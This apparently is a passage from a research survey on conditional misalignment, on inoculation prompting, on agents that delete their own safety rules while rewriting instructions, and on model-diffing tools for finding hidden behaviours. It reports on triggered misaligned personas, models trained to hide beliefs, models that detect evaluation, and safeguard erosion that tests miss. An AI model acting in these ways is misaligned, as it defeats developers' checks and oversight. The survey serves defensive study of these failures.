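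Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model appeared aligned without the instruction, but harmless instructions, such as one to be direct and honest, could bring the misalignment back. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

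In a second experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when tested without the instruction, but did so almost every time when it was restored. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in many cases. With a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to the original had this effect, so it is hard to predict which instructions will trigger the behaviour.

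Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Their models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both conditions in simpler supervised training on false answers to trivia questions. With the training prompt restored, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to general questions were misaligned after it had learned from its own false answers, compared with 21.6% after it had learned from another model's. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way from learning from its own answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers, adding reasoning to those answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

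These experiments show that a clean result on general questions is weak evidence of alignment when the training data may contain bad examples. A developer who has the data can ask the same questions in the format of each kind of training example. This would have exposed the coding trigger, but probably not all the instructions that brought back the Hitler persona. The experiments used small amounts of deliberately bad data and no reinforcement learning, so we can't use them to estimate how often conditional misalignment occurs in commercial models.

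The mixing result also matters for the comparison of training-time defences, because the defence that did best, selected harmless data, is a form of mixing. Kaczér and colleagues asked eight general questions in three formats each and averaged the results. After training on insecure code with selected data, only 0.3% of the answers were misaligned, so the rate could not have been much above 1% in any one format. But they used the same questions for every dataset and did not test cues matched to the medical, legal or security data. They also counted bad answers to questions from those fields as successful learning. Their comparison therefore does not show whether selected data removed the misalignment or partly hid it.

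Testing a model can change its behaviour, since some models can detect when they are being evaluated. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) cites Petri 2.0, an auditing tool whose 2026 release includes improved countermeasures against this.

### Losing safeguards before they are needed

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied AI agents that rewrite their own instructions. The agents' weights never changed, so the results concern only written rules. When several rules prevent the same harm, deleting one may have no visible effect because the others still prevent it. A test then shows only whatever the agent gained from having fewer rules to follow.

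In the main experiment, an agent's notes contained login details for several apps, and some of the details belonged to another user. Four rules protected against misuse. One labelled each note with its owner, and another told the agent to check stored details against the requester's own. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of these rules was enough on its own. The other two, a check of the account after login and a general warning, only reduced the harm.

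So and colleagues measured the harm rate $h$ for every combination of rules and called a combination protected if the rate was at most $\tau = 5\%$. They defined the margin of a set of rules $T$ as the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected:

$$m(T)=\min\{\,|T\setminus T'| : T'\subseteq T,\; h(T')>\tau\,\}$$

The full set had a margin of 2, because the agent became unsafe only after losing both of the rules that were each sufficient alone. Deleting one of them reduces the margin to 1 while the agent stays safe. If the model remains protected after a deletion, a test with $k$ harm-related tasks has at most a $1-(1-\tau)^k$ chance of detecting any new harm. With four such tasks, the chance is at most 19%.

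The table compares five acceptance rules. In each of eight rounds, a program proposed deleting one of the rules remaining in the instructions. Then So and colleagues ran the surviving instructions with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

| Accept a deletion if | Runs that ended unprotected | Average margin left | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
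| It also does no new harm in the same batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| It also stays safe in 120 extra harm tests | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and would stay safe after losing any one remaining rule | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Its gain in solved tasks is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The 120 extra tests kept the agent safe with its original model but did not preserve the spare rules. The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, relied mainly on the ownership labels, so it misused accounts when they were missing. But Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, and the difference nearly disappeared with two stronger models, so the harm depends on a later switch to a model that needs the missing rules.

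The significance test did well here partly because it rejected almost every change. It accepted a change with a true gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time. It failed when a safeguard lowered the agent's task success, because deleting the safeguard then counted as an improvement. In a second simulated environment, where one rule lowered task success by 15 points, all six runs stayed protected when the test used 20 tasks, but all six ended up unprotected when it used 40. The additional data made the test better at detecting the gain in task success, but the test did not measure the loss of protection.

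So and colleagues also tried a built-in constraint, freezing the safety rules while a language model rewrote everything else. All four runs stayed safe with the original model, and misuse with the weaker one was only 1.9%. In the second environment, freezing the most important rule lowered task success by 5 points, while requiring safety even if any one rule was lost lowered it by 35. Freezing protects only the text it covers, and in one run the language model added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

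Weights may lose spare protection in a similar way, since misalignment returned in Soligo and colleagues' models after a little further training without the KL penalty. But developers have no list of safeguards in the weights to remove one at a time. The closest test might be to apply the same small extra update to copies of the incumbent and the candidate and see whether the candidate's refusals weaken sooner.

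### Comparing the model before and after the update

Acceptance tests measure behaviours that developers chose in advance. Developers can also search for any difference between the old and new models, then decide whether it matters. Researchers call this model diffing, after the software tools that show which lines of a program have changed.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an agent, a language model that writes prompts, compares two models' answers and refines its guesses over up to ten rounds. When the agent compared two Gemini models, it found that the newer one made its brave heroes male and often named them Elias Thorne, which few developers would have written a test for. The agent almost always did better on subtle changes the researchers had planted than a similar agent that could see only the changed model. But it was better at identifying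 a change than at identifying the conditions that triggered it, which is a serious weakness for detecting conditional misalignment.

The agent also missed the main change in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female, though it noticed that the model's answers had become shorter and less structured. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that two other methods missed the same assumption. One used a language model to compare the answers, and the other used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a neural network's signals into separate features. Both methods did identify the harmful advice given by an emergently misaligned Qwen model.

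Other methods compare the raw scores, or logits, that the two models give to each possible next word. Goodfire exaggerates the difference and generates text from the result:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, the medical model's harmful answers rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 90 amplified answers, rather than about 30,000 ordinary ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. The method can reveal a rare behaviour but can't be used to estimate how often users would meet it, because it makes the behaviour more common.

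Kocher and colleagues run both models on 1,000 ordinary passages without generating any text, look at the first 30 positions in each, and count which words most often have the largest increases in score. They tried this on a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer and then trained to hide them. The words pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that scoring systems favour recipes with chocolate in them, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Different passages revealed different beliefs. Words for colours, which related to a belief about Spanish answers, emerged from Spanish or multilingual text. The choice of text therefore limits what developers can find, just as the choice of questions limits what a test can find.

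A comparison can also use the models' internal signals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in these signals even when the model processes unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues found that the signs became harder to detect when the training data also included ordinary text, as a realistic update's data often would. Their method did better at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as narrow data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the weights instead and keeps only the strongest direction of change, where implanted behaviours seem to concentrate.

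Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that sorts internal features into those two models share and those only one has. In all five attempts, it found a feature linked to pro-government censorship in a Chinese model. With that feature suppressed, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but nobody has shown this. The researchers had not yet applied the tool to frontier models, and one comparison can produce thousands of features, most of them unimportant.

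The largest internal differences are not always the ones that cause a behaviour. To address this, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared good and bad answers from the same model and estimated which features contributed most to the bad ones (*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025). One feature, associated with provocative language, had the strongest effect both on broad misalignment and on undesirable validation of users' beliefs. Their method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it is more useful for explaining a known failure than for finding an unknown one.

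Some apparent differences come from the comparison tool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example with known features. One such false difference appeared when the tool had 1,024 slots for 700 features and vanished when it had 4,096 slots for 450. A developer should therefore confirm any suspicious difference by changing the feature and checking the model's answers, then measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary tests without amplification.
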